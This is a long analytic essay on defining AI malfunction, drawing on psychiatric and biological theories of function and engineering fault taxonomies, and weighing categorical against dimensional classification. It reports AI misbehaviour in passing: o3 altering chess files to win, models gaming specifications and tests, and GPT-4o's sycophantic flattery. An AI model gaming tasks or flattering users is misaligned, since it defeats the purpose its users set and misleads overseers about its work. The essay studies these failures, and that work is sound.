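# What counts as dysfunction in an AI system, and whether to classify failures by category or by dimension

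## The two questions, with four cases to test the answers on

Chatbots state false things with confidence, coding assistants introduce bugs, and image classifiers mislabel photographs when the lighting changes. Developers, regulators and researchers record such failures, partly to fix them and partly to compare AI systems. They need a rule for what belongs in the record and a scheme for arranging the entries. The rule and the scheme raise separate questions, but people often treat them as one.

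The rule depends on what counts as a malfunction, the general word for any failure of a system to do what it should. A room can overheat because the thermostat's sensor has broken, or because somebody has set a working thermostat to 35 degrees. Only the broken sensor is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. With AI systems, the question constantly comes up of whether something went wrong in the system or the system correctly executed a flawed specification, that is, a flawed statement of what it should do. This is harder to settle than with a thermostat because there is usually no dial to check.

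What counts as a malfunction and whether to sort failures into types or place them on scales are separate questions. A researcher can score chatbots from 0 to 100 for flattery without deciding whether flattery is a malfunction. An engineer can be certain that a system malfunctioned and still not know whether the failure belongs in its own category or is an extreme form of something all systems do to some degree. Psychiatrists have argued over both questions for decades, and several classifications of AI failures now borrow from psychiatric ones.

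### Four cases

Any answer should be able to handle the following cases, which differ in how the trouble arose.

- In March 2023 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the leak to a bug in an open-source library that the company used for caching (keeping data in fast temporary storage), and added that the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window.
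- In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable".
- A reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had the task of beating a strong chess program and altered the game's files in order to win. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the research group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 hacked the chess environment in 88% of runs when outmatched, without any nudge to do so.
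- A language model that somebody asks for legal authorities supplies a case that does not exist. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found three attorneys in breach of professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them.

### How developers make a language model, and where a standard of correctness comes in

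A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes making such a model as a series of stages. Each stage has its own standard that one could use to judge behaviour right or wrong.

The longest stage is pretraining. Developers train the model on an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model predicts the text badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights. The procedure compares predictions only with the text, so a model that reproduces a false sentence from the training data has predicted correctly. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular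 way of behaving.

Next, in fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. An output now counts as correct if it is close to these examples, so correctness depends on who or what wrote them and the standard used for a good answer.

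Then the model learns from rewards, a method known as reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The score can come from an automatic check of the answer for mathematics and code, but for most conversation it comes, directly or indirectly, from human preferences. OpenAI combines several signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The standard for a good response is then a number, and somebody has to choose how much weight each signal gets in it.

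Finally, developers build the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins models to a chat interface, web access and other components. One component is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places ahead of the user's conversation. It is a standard written in plain language, and developers can change it without retraining the model. To reduce GPT-4o's flattery quickly, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night. Fully restoring the older version took about 24 hours more. Each user's request adds another standard, since a reply can obey the system prompt and still miss what the user asked for.

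The designers' intentions lie behind all of these, and may never have been written down. "Specification" can mean the intention, a written document or the training objective, and these do not always agree. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The Model Spec discouraged flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Anyone who asks whether the updated model met its specification has to say which specification they mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as intended "by the developer or user", which leaves open whose intention counts when the two want different things.

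### Fault, error and failure

The best-known version of engineers' vocabulary for breakdowns comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It describes a causal chain in which faults cause errors and errors can cause failures. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

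The caching bug shows the chain from fault to error to failure. The library kept a pool of shared connections between OpenAI's server and its temporary storage, and reused each connection once a request had finished. The fault was a flaw in the code that left a reply in the connection if its request was cancelled after it had gone out but before the reply came back. The next, unrelated request could then pick up that reply. The flaw did little visible harm until 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI inadvertently made a change to its server that caused a spike in cancelled requests. The error was a connection with a stray reply in it. Usually the mismatch produced a server error and the user had to try again, which is a mild failure. Occasionally the stray data happened to be of the expected type, and one person's details appeared on another person's screen.

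Nobody can trace the flattery of GPT-4o to a line of code in this way. Yu, Tan and colleagues nevertheless extend the vocabulary to AI in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024). They count semantically incorrect text as a failure, and they look for faults in algorithms, model design and data, across six layers from the user-facing service down to the hardware. This gives investigators places to look but doesn't tell them which of many contributing causes to call the fault. Somebody has to decide that, as the words "adjudged or hypothesized" imply.

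The 2004 definitions also apply to the thermostat problem. Avižienis and colleagues define a system's function as what people intend it to do. In their account, a service can fail because it doesn't comply with its functional specification or because the specification didn't adequately describe the function, so a system can meet its specification and still fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) goes further and treats safety as separate from fulfilling an intention. An automated car that moves into the correct lane for a turn does what its designers required, but it may still force another driver to brake hard. Safety engineers would write a further requirement to prevent that. A system can therefore do what its designers intended and still be unsafe, so harm alone doesn't show that it malfunctioned.

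Sources define the three words differently. In the definitions Khlaaf takes from a 2017 international standard, an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the error's manifestation in the software, so error comes before fault. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, note that "error" in the IEEE engineering association's glossary corresponds to "fault" in the scheme of Avižienis and Laprie. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, as *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) summarises her, treats every failure as a fault but not every fault as a failure. The 2017 standard itself, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, gives numbered alternative definitions for a term and refers readers to the source standards for guidance. The confusion has practical effects. When two members of Feinbube's team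 independently labelled research papers by the link in the chain that each paper modelled, their labels at first differed, at least in part, for 73 papers. A failure record that does not define these words will collect entries that use them differently.

### Categories, dimensions and the thing that gets the label

A category is a type that a case either belongs to or doesn't. A broken bone fits this definition because the bone either has a break in it or doesn't, even if a doctor might miss a hairline crack. A dimension is a scale on which every case has a position, such as blood pressure, which everyone has and which runs smoothly from low to high. Nothing in the body marks the point at which blood pressure becomes too high, so doctors choose that point based on risk and treatment.

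Engineers have mostly worked with categories. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints and judge 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. Psychiatry offers both categorical and dimensional models. The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines disorders mostly as categories. Researchers who follow RDoC, the US Research Domain Criteria, study dimensions of functioning that cut across diagnoses. HiTOP, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, uses dimensions derived from how symptoms vary together. Among AI classifications, *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) takes its structure from psychiatric manuals and lists 32 dysfunctions. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the medical case report and groups AI conditions into five categories.

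Before choosing between categories and dimensions, one has to choose the unit of classification, which may be a single output, an episode such as one game of chess, a whole model, or a causal mechanism. The unit can affect which form fits better. A particular legal citation either refers to a real case or does not, so invention looks like a category. But models invent citations at rates anywhere from never to nearly always, which makes invention look like a dimension when the unit is a whole model. Some of the disagreement over categories and dimensions may come from people who have different units in mind.

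### What depends on the answers

The answers most immediately affect how a failure is repaired. OpenAI fixed the caching bug by writing a patch and sending it to the library's maintainers, who released it. The flattering update had no faulty line of code to patch, so the company went back to an earlier version and began changing how it used feedback and what it tested before a launch. Jeong describes two hypothetical models that both invent facts, one because its training data contain errors and the other because its system prompt pushes it to answer regardless of its confidence. Better data would help the first, and a rewritten prompt would help the second. Someone who concludes that an invented citation is not a malfunction will look for a remedy outside the system, perhaps with the lawyers who should have checked the brief, as the Delaware judge did.

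The answers also determine what people report. Yu and colleagues count both an unreachable service and a wrong sentence as failures, so a register using their definition would include both ChatGPT's 173 outages in 2023 and its false statements. *Psychopathia Machinalis* counts only persistent patterns that go beyond isolated errors or simple bugs. That excludes the caching bug, and it excludes an invented citation unless the model invents them repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented legal precedents under "malfunctions", the heading it also uses for scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Totals from registers with such different criteria are not comparable.

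The same problem affects comparisons between models. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, includes chess and Go games against strong programs. Its judge counts an attempt to get help from an outside chess engine as cheating, although the task does not explicitly prohibit such help. If the judge allowed everything not explicitly prohibited, the same attempt would not count as cheating, and the models' ranking might change.

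The unit matters just as much. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want. The researchers tested models in eight settings and found the highest average rate in Grok 4 and the lowest in two Claude models. In the coding settings, a single submission counts as gaming if the program passes every test, including one that the researchers deliberately made wrong. In the customer-service setting, the score is the difference between how often a model withholds a rating link from angry customers and how often it withholds the link from friendly ones, so no single conversation counts as gaming. The averages that rank the models combine the two kinds of measurement.

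## Deciding what the system is for, theories of function and harmful dysfunction

A lawyer who receives an invented citation from a language model knows something went wrong. But calling it a malfunction of the model requires knowing what the model should have done, and each stage of its development sets a different standard. Philosophers faced a similar problem in biology. Nobody designed the heart, yet doctors speak of heart failure, and everyone agrees that the heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise. Philosophers developed theories of function to explain why. Different theories base the standard on what is typical of a species, evolutionary history, a part's contribution to the whole or, for tools and machines, somebody's purpose.

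### Standards from biology

The philosopher of medicine Christopher Boorse defined a disease in 1977 as something that interferes with a normal biological function and so detracts from survival or reproduction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019). He later defined it statistically, as an internal state that depresses some functional ability below the level typical for the species, given the organism's age and sex. Age matters, for example, because a healthy six-year-old cannot have children and a healthy thirty-year-old usually can. An unusually strong heart may be as rare as a weak one, but it is not a disease because its function is not below the typical level.

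Boorse wanted a definition that biologists could apply regardless of their value judgments about the lives involved. His critics doubt that he succeeded, because someone has to choose the group a patient is compared with. They also object that the definition cannot distinguish a defect from a mere difference. It also works poorly for conditions that nearly everyone has. Most adults have had some tooth decay, so a standard based on the average adult would count it as normal, a problem Boorse himself recognised.

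In a 1973 article, Larry Wright defined function by history. On his account, pumping is the heart's function if hearts are there because they pump, and pumping is a result of their being there. The noise a heart makes is also a result of having a heart, but it doesn't explain why anyone has one. Boorse replied with a counterexample in which a hose leaks poisonous gas and knocks out a scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so on Wright's account releasing gas is its function.

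Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoided this result by tying function to selection. For Neander, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of it. Philosophers call these functions selected effects, or etiological functions, because they depend on the trait's history. Leaking is not a leak's function, because no earlier leaks were selected for leaking. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, even if it can no longer pump, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. A trait also doesn't have to perform its function often. Millikan pointed out that most sperm never reach an egg, though their function is to fertilise one.

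Robert Cummins's 1975 account of function leaves out history. It explains what a whole system can do by what its parts do. The heart's pumping helps to explain how the body can carry nutrients to its tissues, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that capacity. If the capacity under study is a doctor's ability to diagnose disease with a stethoscope, the heart's noise has a function too. Engineers and biologists often analyze systems this way, but the method gives them no standard of failure. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) applies that criticism to neural networks, arguing that on Cummins's account, a component that stops making its usual contribution merely plays a different causal role.

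### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

Since 1992, Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and psychiatry, has defined a mental disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", combining a historical standard of function with a judgement about harm. The condition must harm the person, or deprive them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture. It must also result from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps to explain, through evolution, why the mechanism exists and has the structure it has. Wakefield regards the dysfunction requirement as a matter of fact, unlike the harm requirement, which depends on a culture's values.

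Without the harm requirement, too many conditions would count as disorders. Some people have two fused toes, or a heart on the right side of the chest, because something went wrong in their development. Most live well, and few doctors would call them ill. If a mechanism that causes aging failed and someone lived to 130 in good health, the failure would hardly be a disease.

Dropping the dysfunction requirement is more dangerous. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the American South, proposed a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. Running away was unusual, broke the rules of slaveholding society, and exposed the runaway to terrible punishment. Drapetomania could therefore have counted as a disorder under a definition that required only harm by the standards of the surrounding culture. On Wakefield's account, Cartwright was wrong because nothing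 in a person who flees slavery has failed to do what evolution shaped it to do. The account lets us say that a whole society was mistaken about a disorder, which we couldn't say if the definition depended on that society's standards.

Ordinary grief is a useful test because the person who would receive the diagnosis really is suffering. A bereaved person may sleep badly, lose interest in food and be unable to work. Wakefield denies that ordinary grief is a disorder, since intense sadness after a loss is how a healthy human mind responds. If the sadness never eases, or loses all connection with the loss, a mechanism may have failed. The DSM once exempted recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of depression. Its editors dropped the exemption in the fifth edition, published in 2013, and critics including Wakefield accused them of turning a normal feeling into an illness.

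### Objections, and how Wakefield answers them

One objection is that nobody knows what evolution selected most mental mechanisms for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lilienfeld and Marino, and Murphy and Stich, criticize Wakefield for relying on unsupported assumptions about natural selection. Wakefield answers that a concept can be clear even where knowledge is missing. People knew centuries before Darwin that eyes were for seeing and that blindness was a disorder, because they could infer the function of eyes from how well they are suited to sight. This seems right about blindness, but it helps less with a disputed diagnosis, where two clinicians may make opposite guesses about what low mood did for our ancestors and have no way to check them.

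Lilienfeld and Marino also argued that many human abilities are by-products of evolution. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have favoured readers, but psychiatrists and psychologists treat a severe inability to read as a disorder. Wakefield replies that the disorder lies in an older mechanism on which reading depends, perhaps one for processing speech sounds or visual shapes. On his account, a child who cannot read only because nobody has taught them has no such failure and therefore no disorder. The reply is consistent, but it depends on researchers finding a failed mechanism behind each condition that deserves to be called a disorder.

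Mismatch is a different difficulty, in which a trait causes harm because it doesn't fit its present surroundings, even though no part is broken. A craving for sugar and fat helped people when food was scarce, but it makes many people ill now that food is plentiful. The philosopher Justin Garson has suggested that at least some mental disorders are mismatches. Wakefield accepts that a pure mismatch is not a disorder on his account, but adds that doctors can still treat it, as they treat the pain of childbirth.

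Mismatch has close parallels in machine learning. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) gives the example of a system that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus then mutates, and after a few years those symptoms are less common among people who have it. The system works as it did before, but it makes more mistakes. Those mistakes would not count as malfunctions under Wakefield's dysfunction requirement, although a hospital would want them to.

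Critics also doubt that dysfunction is as factual as Wakefield thinks. He argues that what selection favoured is a historical fact whether or not anyone approves of it, and evolution may well have favoured some jealousy and violence. His critics respond that using evolutionary history as the standard of health is already a value judgement. They can both be right, because a clinician who adopts the historical standard can't decide by taste what counts as dysfunction, but nobody has to adopt that standard because of the history itself. In AI, people also write the selection criteria used in training, so a factual claim about what training favoured is a claim about somebody's values and how well a scoring procedure captured them.

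Finally, a disorder may involve no failed mechanism. Some researchers regard a disorder such as depression as a network of symptoms that keep each other going. Bad sleep causes tiredness, tiredness makes work harder, trouble at work causes worry, and worry spoils the next night's sleep. If they are right, depression can be severe and lasting without any underlying part failing to do its job. Wakefield could then call it a disorder only if he found a dysfunction somewhere in the loop.

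### The purposes of designers and users

An artefact's function seems easier to determine, since people make artefacts for a reason. The engineering definitions of Avižienis and colleagues identify a system's function with what people intend it to do. But in a neural network, developers choose the overall task and training fills in the internal workings. The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque network have no functions that derive from intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about what those components do.

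*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a way around this using what it calls deployment functions. An AI system has a deployment function to do something if agents design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict the next word. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system's function. The paper compares this to ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. It argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them, because that was how the minerals helped the concrete do what its builders wanted.

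This proposal adds a human purpose at the top level of Cummins's analysis, which supplies the standard of failure that Cummins lacks. It leaves a gap for components, however, because a component has a function by contributing to the system's task and malfunctions when it doesn't contribute. To say that a malfunctioning component once had the function, the proposal refers to its "characteristic contribution". What is characteristic of a component depends on how it usually behaves or how it behaved before, so the proposal still needs some of Boorse's statistics or some history.

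Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish an artefact's effect function from its purpose function, which helps when a system does one thing and people want it for another. They credit the distinction to the philosophers of technology Vermaas (2009) and van Eck (2015). The effect function is the desired effect of the artefact's behaviour. For an electric screwdriver, this is tightening or loosening screws. The purpose function is the state of affairs to which that effect should contribute, such as a painting on the wall. In machine learning, the effect function is typically a prediction or a classification, while the purpose function may be a diagnosis or a decision about treatment.

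A medical case shows how what a system is trained to predict can differ from what its users need. Caruana and colleagues studied a system that estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they treat these patients aggressively in intensive care, and the system had learned from the results of that treatment. The low ranking may have been accurate as a prediction of who would die under existing care. But hospitals wanted the prediction for triage, which requires an estimate of the danger before treatment. Sending asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would have denied them the intensive care that had reduced their risk.

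Caruana and colleagues recommended a simpler and more explainable model. Ratti and Zuchowski prefer to document what the training data reflect and to check whether that kind of prediction is suitable for triage at all. Ratti and Zuchowski's diagnosis seems to fit the case better, since the problem was how the prediction related to its use. A simple model could have learned the same pattern from the same records, although its users might have noticed it sooner.

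Sometimes a system's purpose is flawed. Ratti and Zuchowski cite the idea of detecting criminality from photographs of faces, which has no support in theories of crime, so classifying faces more accurately wouldn't help. In other cases, people misdescribe a system's effect. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a study in which a system appeared to identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes, with accuracies of 95 to 100%. A later analysis invalidated the result. The system had sorted its samples accurately, but by something other than the microbes in them. Many of the supposedly microbial sequences could have been mislabeled human DNA, and some of the species live in extreme environments where there are no humans.

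### What training selects for

A trained network also has a history, so the selected-effects theory can apply to it directly. During training, a procedure called gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, the number that measures the model's error. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

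After many training steps, the network contains arrangements of weights that reduced the loss, and many that didn't are gone. We can therefore ask which of an internal component's effects explains why it is there, much as Neander would ask about a heart.

Whether training counts as selection is open to argument. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call it a form of artificial selection but note an important difference from evolution, which is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference doesn't seem to rule out selection, because a selected effect has to explain why a component persists, and it can do so whether the variations arose by chance or by calculation. A bigger difficulty is that gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among the offspring of many. Training may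 be closer to learning than to breeding, but several theories of function allow learning to confer functions too.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, revised 2026) gives the fullest argument that it does so in language models. The paper addresses whether a model's internal states can be about the world when the model has seen only text. They argue that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it, because smoke has no such function. A cell in the visual system that evolution favoured for detecting edges can be wrong, because detecting edges is its function and it sometimes fires when no edge is there.

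Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a proximate function from an ultimate one. The proximate function of a language model is to predict the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. The ultimate function is what the model achieves by predicting. Their main argument is based on training with human ratings. The raters' criteria include truthfulness, so internal states that help the model answer accurately persist because of the information they carry. They conclude that the model thereby gains the function of producing true statements, and that it fails to perform this function when it states a falsehood. A model can have this function even if it often makes errors. Prey animals often mistake a harmless noise for a predator, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed attack, but their alarm system still has the function of detecting predators.

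Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for pretraining. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text efficiently by tracking the situation behind the words. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in the model's internal activity that encoded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they flipped a piece from one player to the other in this internal record, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. The model therefore used the record, and tracking the board had presumably helped it to predict. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such tracking only in limited domains, because most writing doesn't follow rules as strict as Othello's.

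Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes the condition exact. Suppose that a model keeps only a summary of the state of the world behind a text. The lowest loss it can reach is then a sum:

lowest loss = uncertainty that remains even when the state is known + excess

The excess comes from lumping together states that lead to different text. It is a Jensen–Shannon term, which measures how much several probability distributions differ. It is zero only if the summary separates all the states that lead to different training texts. So if the training texts would be the same whether or not an obscure court case exists, tracking whether it exists would not help the model predict them.

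Others doubt that training ever selects for truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that a model's internal features after pretraining represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and annotations. Cojocariu (2026) makes a similar argument in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* by comparing language models with frogs. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so flies themselves shaped its visual system. A language model that states a falsehood loses reward only if a human rater objects, so its connection with the world depends on the rater's.

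Both sides, and two philosophers whose views fall somewhere between them, accept that fine-tuning changes what training selects for. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it hard to identify any function directed at the world in pretraining, but thinks fine-tuning on statements labelled true or false could provide one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that pretrained and fine-tuned models have different tasks. Pretraining stabilises a tendency to continue text in probable ways, whereas training on human ratings discourages answers because they are semantically inappropriate.

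The remaining disagreement is about whether fine-tuning selects for what is true or for what raters believe. The same question arises about toads. We can say that evolution favoured a toad's visual system for detecting flies or, as Goldstein and Levinstein put it, for detecting small, dark, moving objects. A toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only under the first description. A model that tracks the truth and a model that tracks raters' beliefs earn the same reward as long as the raters are right. Their rewards differ when a rater shares a popular misconception or is too busy to look something up.

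The answer probably varies by subject within one model. If an automatic check tests code, a wrong program loses reward whatever anyone believes about it. If a rater judges a paragraph of legal history by how convincing it sounds, training favours convincing paragraphs. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the ratings emphasised factual accuracy. Within those domains, the ICML paper's challenge is strongest where nobody checked the answers against anything other than the raters' own beliefs.

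### One invented citation and several verdicts

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for authorities and receives a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. We can't apply Boorse's standard here without choosing a comparison group and a goal to replace survival and reproduction. If the goal is accuracy and the group is every chatbot on the market, a model that invents more cases than most is dysfunctional and an average one is healthy. The average model would become dysfunctional as its competitors improved, even if it stayed the same. And if every chatbot invented cases, inventing them would count as normal, just as tooth decay would in adults, since nearly all of them have had it.

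On the selected-effects theory, whether a plausible citation to an invented case counts as a failure depends on the model's training. For a base model it doesn't, because a plausible citation is a plausible continuation. If fine-tuning rewarded accurate citations, the same output is a failure. If fine-tuning rewarded whatever raters found believable, the output is a success as long as nobody checks it, and tests that give credit for lucky guesses would push the model in the same direction. Cummins's account yields no verdict, because an explanation of how the model's components produce convincing citations applies equally well to real and invented ones.

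Judged by its deployment function, a chatbot that gives a lawyer fictional cases when asked for real ones has failed on this occasion. A novelist who asked the same model for a fictional precedent would have no complaint. But designers, deployers and users can all give a system functions, and these may conflict. A company may offer a general writing assistant and warn people not to rely on it for legal research, while lawyers use it for that purpose. Distinguishing effect functions from purpose functions at least makes the conflict clear. If the intended effect was fluent text, the system produced that effect but failed in its purpose of supporting a legal argument. If the developer promised accurate answers, the system failed to produce the intended effect too.

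On Wakefield's account, a chatbot's invented citation is a harmful dysfunction only if training selected some mechanism for accuracy and that mechanism failed. If training selected for plausibility instead, the citation can be harmful but is not a dysfunction, as with ordinary grief. The harm also depends on whether anyone relies on the citation, since a lawyer who checks it and deletes it loses only a few minutes. Some philosophers deny that software can dysfunction at all, in which case Wakefield's account would not apply to the chatbot.

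Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that even if a model's words can refer to real things, this doesn't enable it to catch its own mistakes. A model, together with its tools, records and reviewers, has what he calls corrective control only if the whole arrangement can currently detect and repair a new discrepancy between its output and the facts. A model that writes a citation from patterns in text lacks this control because the facts of the case have no current way of influencing the citation, even when it is right. The same model can look the case up if it is connected to a legal database. If it still passes on an invented case, there is a particular part to examine, such as a search that returned nothing or a step that ignored the result.

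The system's purpose looks like the best of these standards for deciding what goes into a record of failures. The people who keep such a record can usually find out what a system is for, especially if they have to write down beforehand what the purpose is and whose it is, but they can seldom find out what training selected each component for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* observes that researchers who study the insides of models also tend to focus on present uses. They want to predict failures and improve performance on current tasks, whatever role a component played during training.

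Selection history matters more for repair. If training rewarded convincing answers, the developer has to change the reward, and searching the network for a broken part would waste time. If training rewarded accuracy and the model is accurate about most courts but wrong about one, the developer should look for a specific fault. Developers can investigate selection history more easily than evolutionary psychologists can, because they can keep the training data, the scoring rules and earlier versions of the model, and can rerun training with a different reward.

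### Whose harm counts

Wakefield's harm requirement refers to harm to the person who has the disorder. An AI system may have no interests to harm, and its failures usually harm people instead. Invented legal authorities can hurt the lawyer who cites them, the client whose argument fails, and the opponent who has to search for cases that don't exist. When ChatGPT's caching bug showed one person's details to another, the person harmed wasn't part of the conversation.

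Cartwright's diagnosis of drapetomania made the mistake of counting harm to others, treating enslaved people's escape as a disease partly because slaveholders lost by it. Counting harm to others is less objectionable with a tool, which has no wellbeing to override. But the same danger exists on a smaller scale whenever one party decides what counts as harm. A chatbot that refuses to help a fraudster frustrates its user but protects the user's victims. An operator who recorded every refusal as a malfunction because it annoyed a customer would be judging the chatbot only by the customer's wishes. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, the parallel with Cartwright's diagnosis will be much closer.

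People affected by the same behaviour may also disagree about whether it harmed them. Users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, but someone who enjoys the flattery and makes a bad decision because of it has been harmed without noticing. Wakefield judges harm by the standards of the person's culture, but a chatbot has users in many cultures, and critics already object to this relativism in psychiatry. Recording who was affected and the kind of harm makes such disagreements easier to handle than a single entry for "harmful" does.

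A failure may also cause harm only later, or not at all. When OpenAI's o3 altered the files of a chess game in an experiment, nobody was harmed. A strict harm requirement would exclude this case, even though the experiment was meant to find such behaviour before it hurts anyone. Gert and Culver's definition of a mental malady includes an increased risk of suffering death, pain, disability, or a loss of freedom, opportunity or pleasure. Critics reply that a risk of disorder is not yet a disorder, and they worry that doctors will diagnose healthy people. This is less of a concern for a failure register, which can list the chess game as a failure of the assigned task and record no harm.

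## Whether software and trained models can malfunction at all

In the essay that introduced his test of machine intelligence, Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of mistake a computer can make. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion is a false result, which a machine can produce even when it has no fault. This kind of error can arise only if someone gives the output a meaning, for example by reading it as an equation or an English sentence. A machine that typed only "0 = 1" would make errors of conclusion even if none of its parts were broken.

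Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. The abstract machines that philosophers like to discuss are mathematical fictions with no circuits to break, so they can make only errors of conclusion. He gave the example of a machine that generalizes from particular observations, a method he expected to give false results occasionally. This describes a language model fairly well. When a model gives a lawyer an invented citation, it has made an error of conclusion, and the computers that ran it were probably working.

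### The argument that software cannot dysfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue that software on real computers resembles Turing's abstract machines in this respect. They rely on the difference between a type, such as a camera model, and a token, such as one particular camera. A compiled program is a software type, and the copy of Skype on somebody's laptop is a token of one.

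They also divide malfunctions into dysfunctions and misfunctions. An artefact dysfunctions when it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect for its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes fails, so it is less reliable than a normal one. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same model miss just as often. An artefact misfunctions when it can do its job but also has a harmful and avoidable side effect. Some Olympus cameras took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer.

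The argument about dysfunction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it does its job worse than one can justifiably expect from tokens of its type.
2. All copies of a program have the same design, so on working hardware they do equally well.
3. If one copy does worse because a chip or a disk has failed, the fault is in the hardware.
4. If every copy gives the wrong result, the fault is in the design, and each copy is doing what the program tells the machine to do.
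5. Therefore no copy of a program can dysfunction.

Floridi and colleagues illustrate the point about design with a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but mistakenly writes an instruction to add them. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12. They judge the copies against the program as written, so they count 7 as the correct output and attribute the mistake to the programmer. To a critic who might blame the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, they reply that a compiler is software too, so the same argument applies to it.

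Floridi and colleagues also deny that a single copy of a program can misfunction, because no normal copy exists to compare it with. In 2008, a patch for the online game EVE Online used the file name boot.ini, which the operating system already used for its start-up instructions. Several thousand computers then failed to start. Floridi and colleagues trace the damage to the patch's design, which all copies shared.

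A program can misfunction as a type, but only in comparison with another program. Suppose every copy of a word processor restarts when someone switches from English to a right-to-left language and indents the text. The word processor misfunctions if a comparable one doesn't restart in the same situation. If it were the only word processor in the world, Floridi and colleagues would compare it with a possible one that met the same requirements without restarting.

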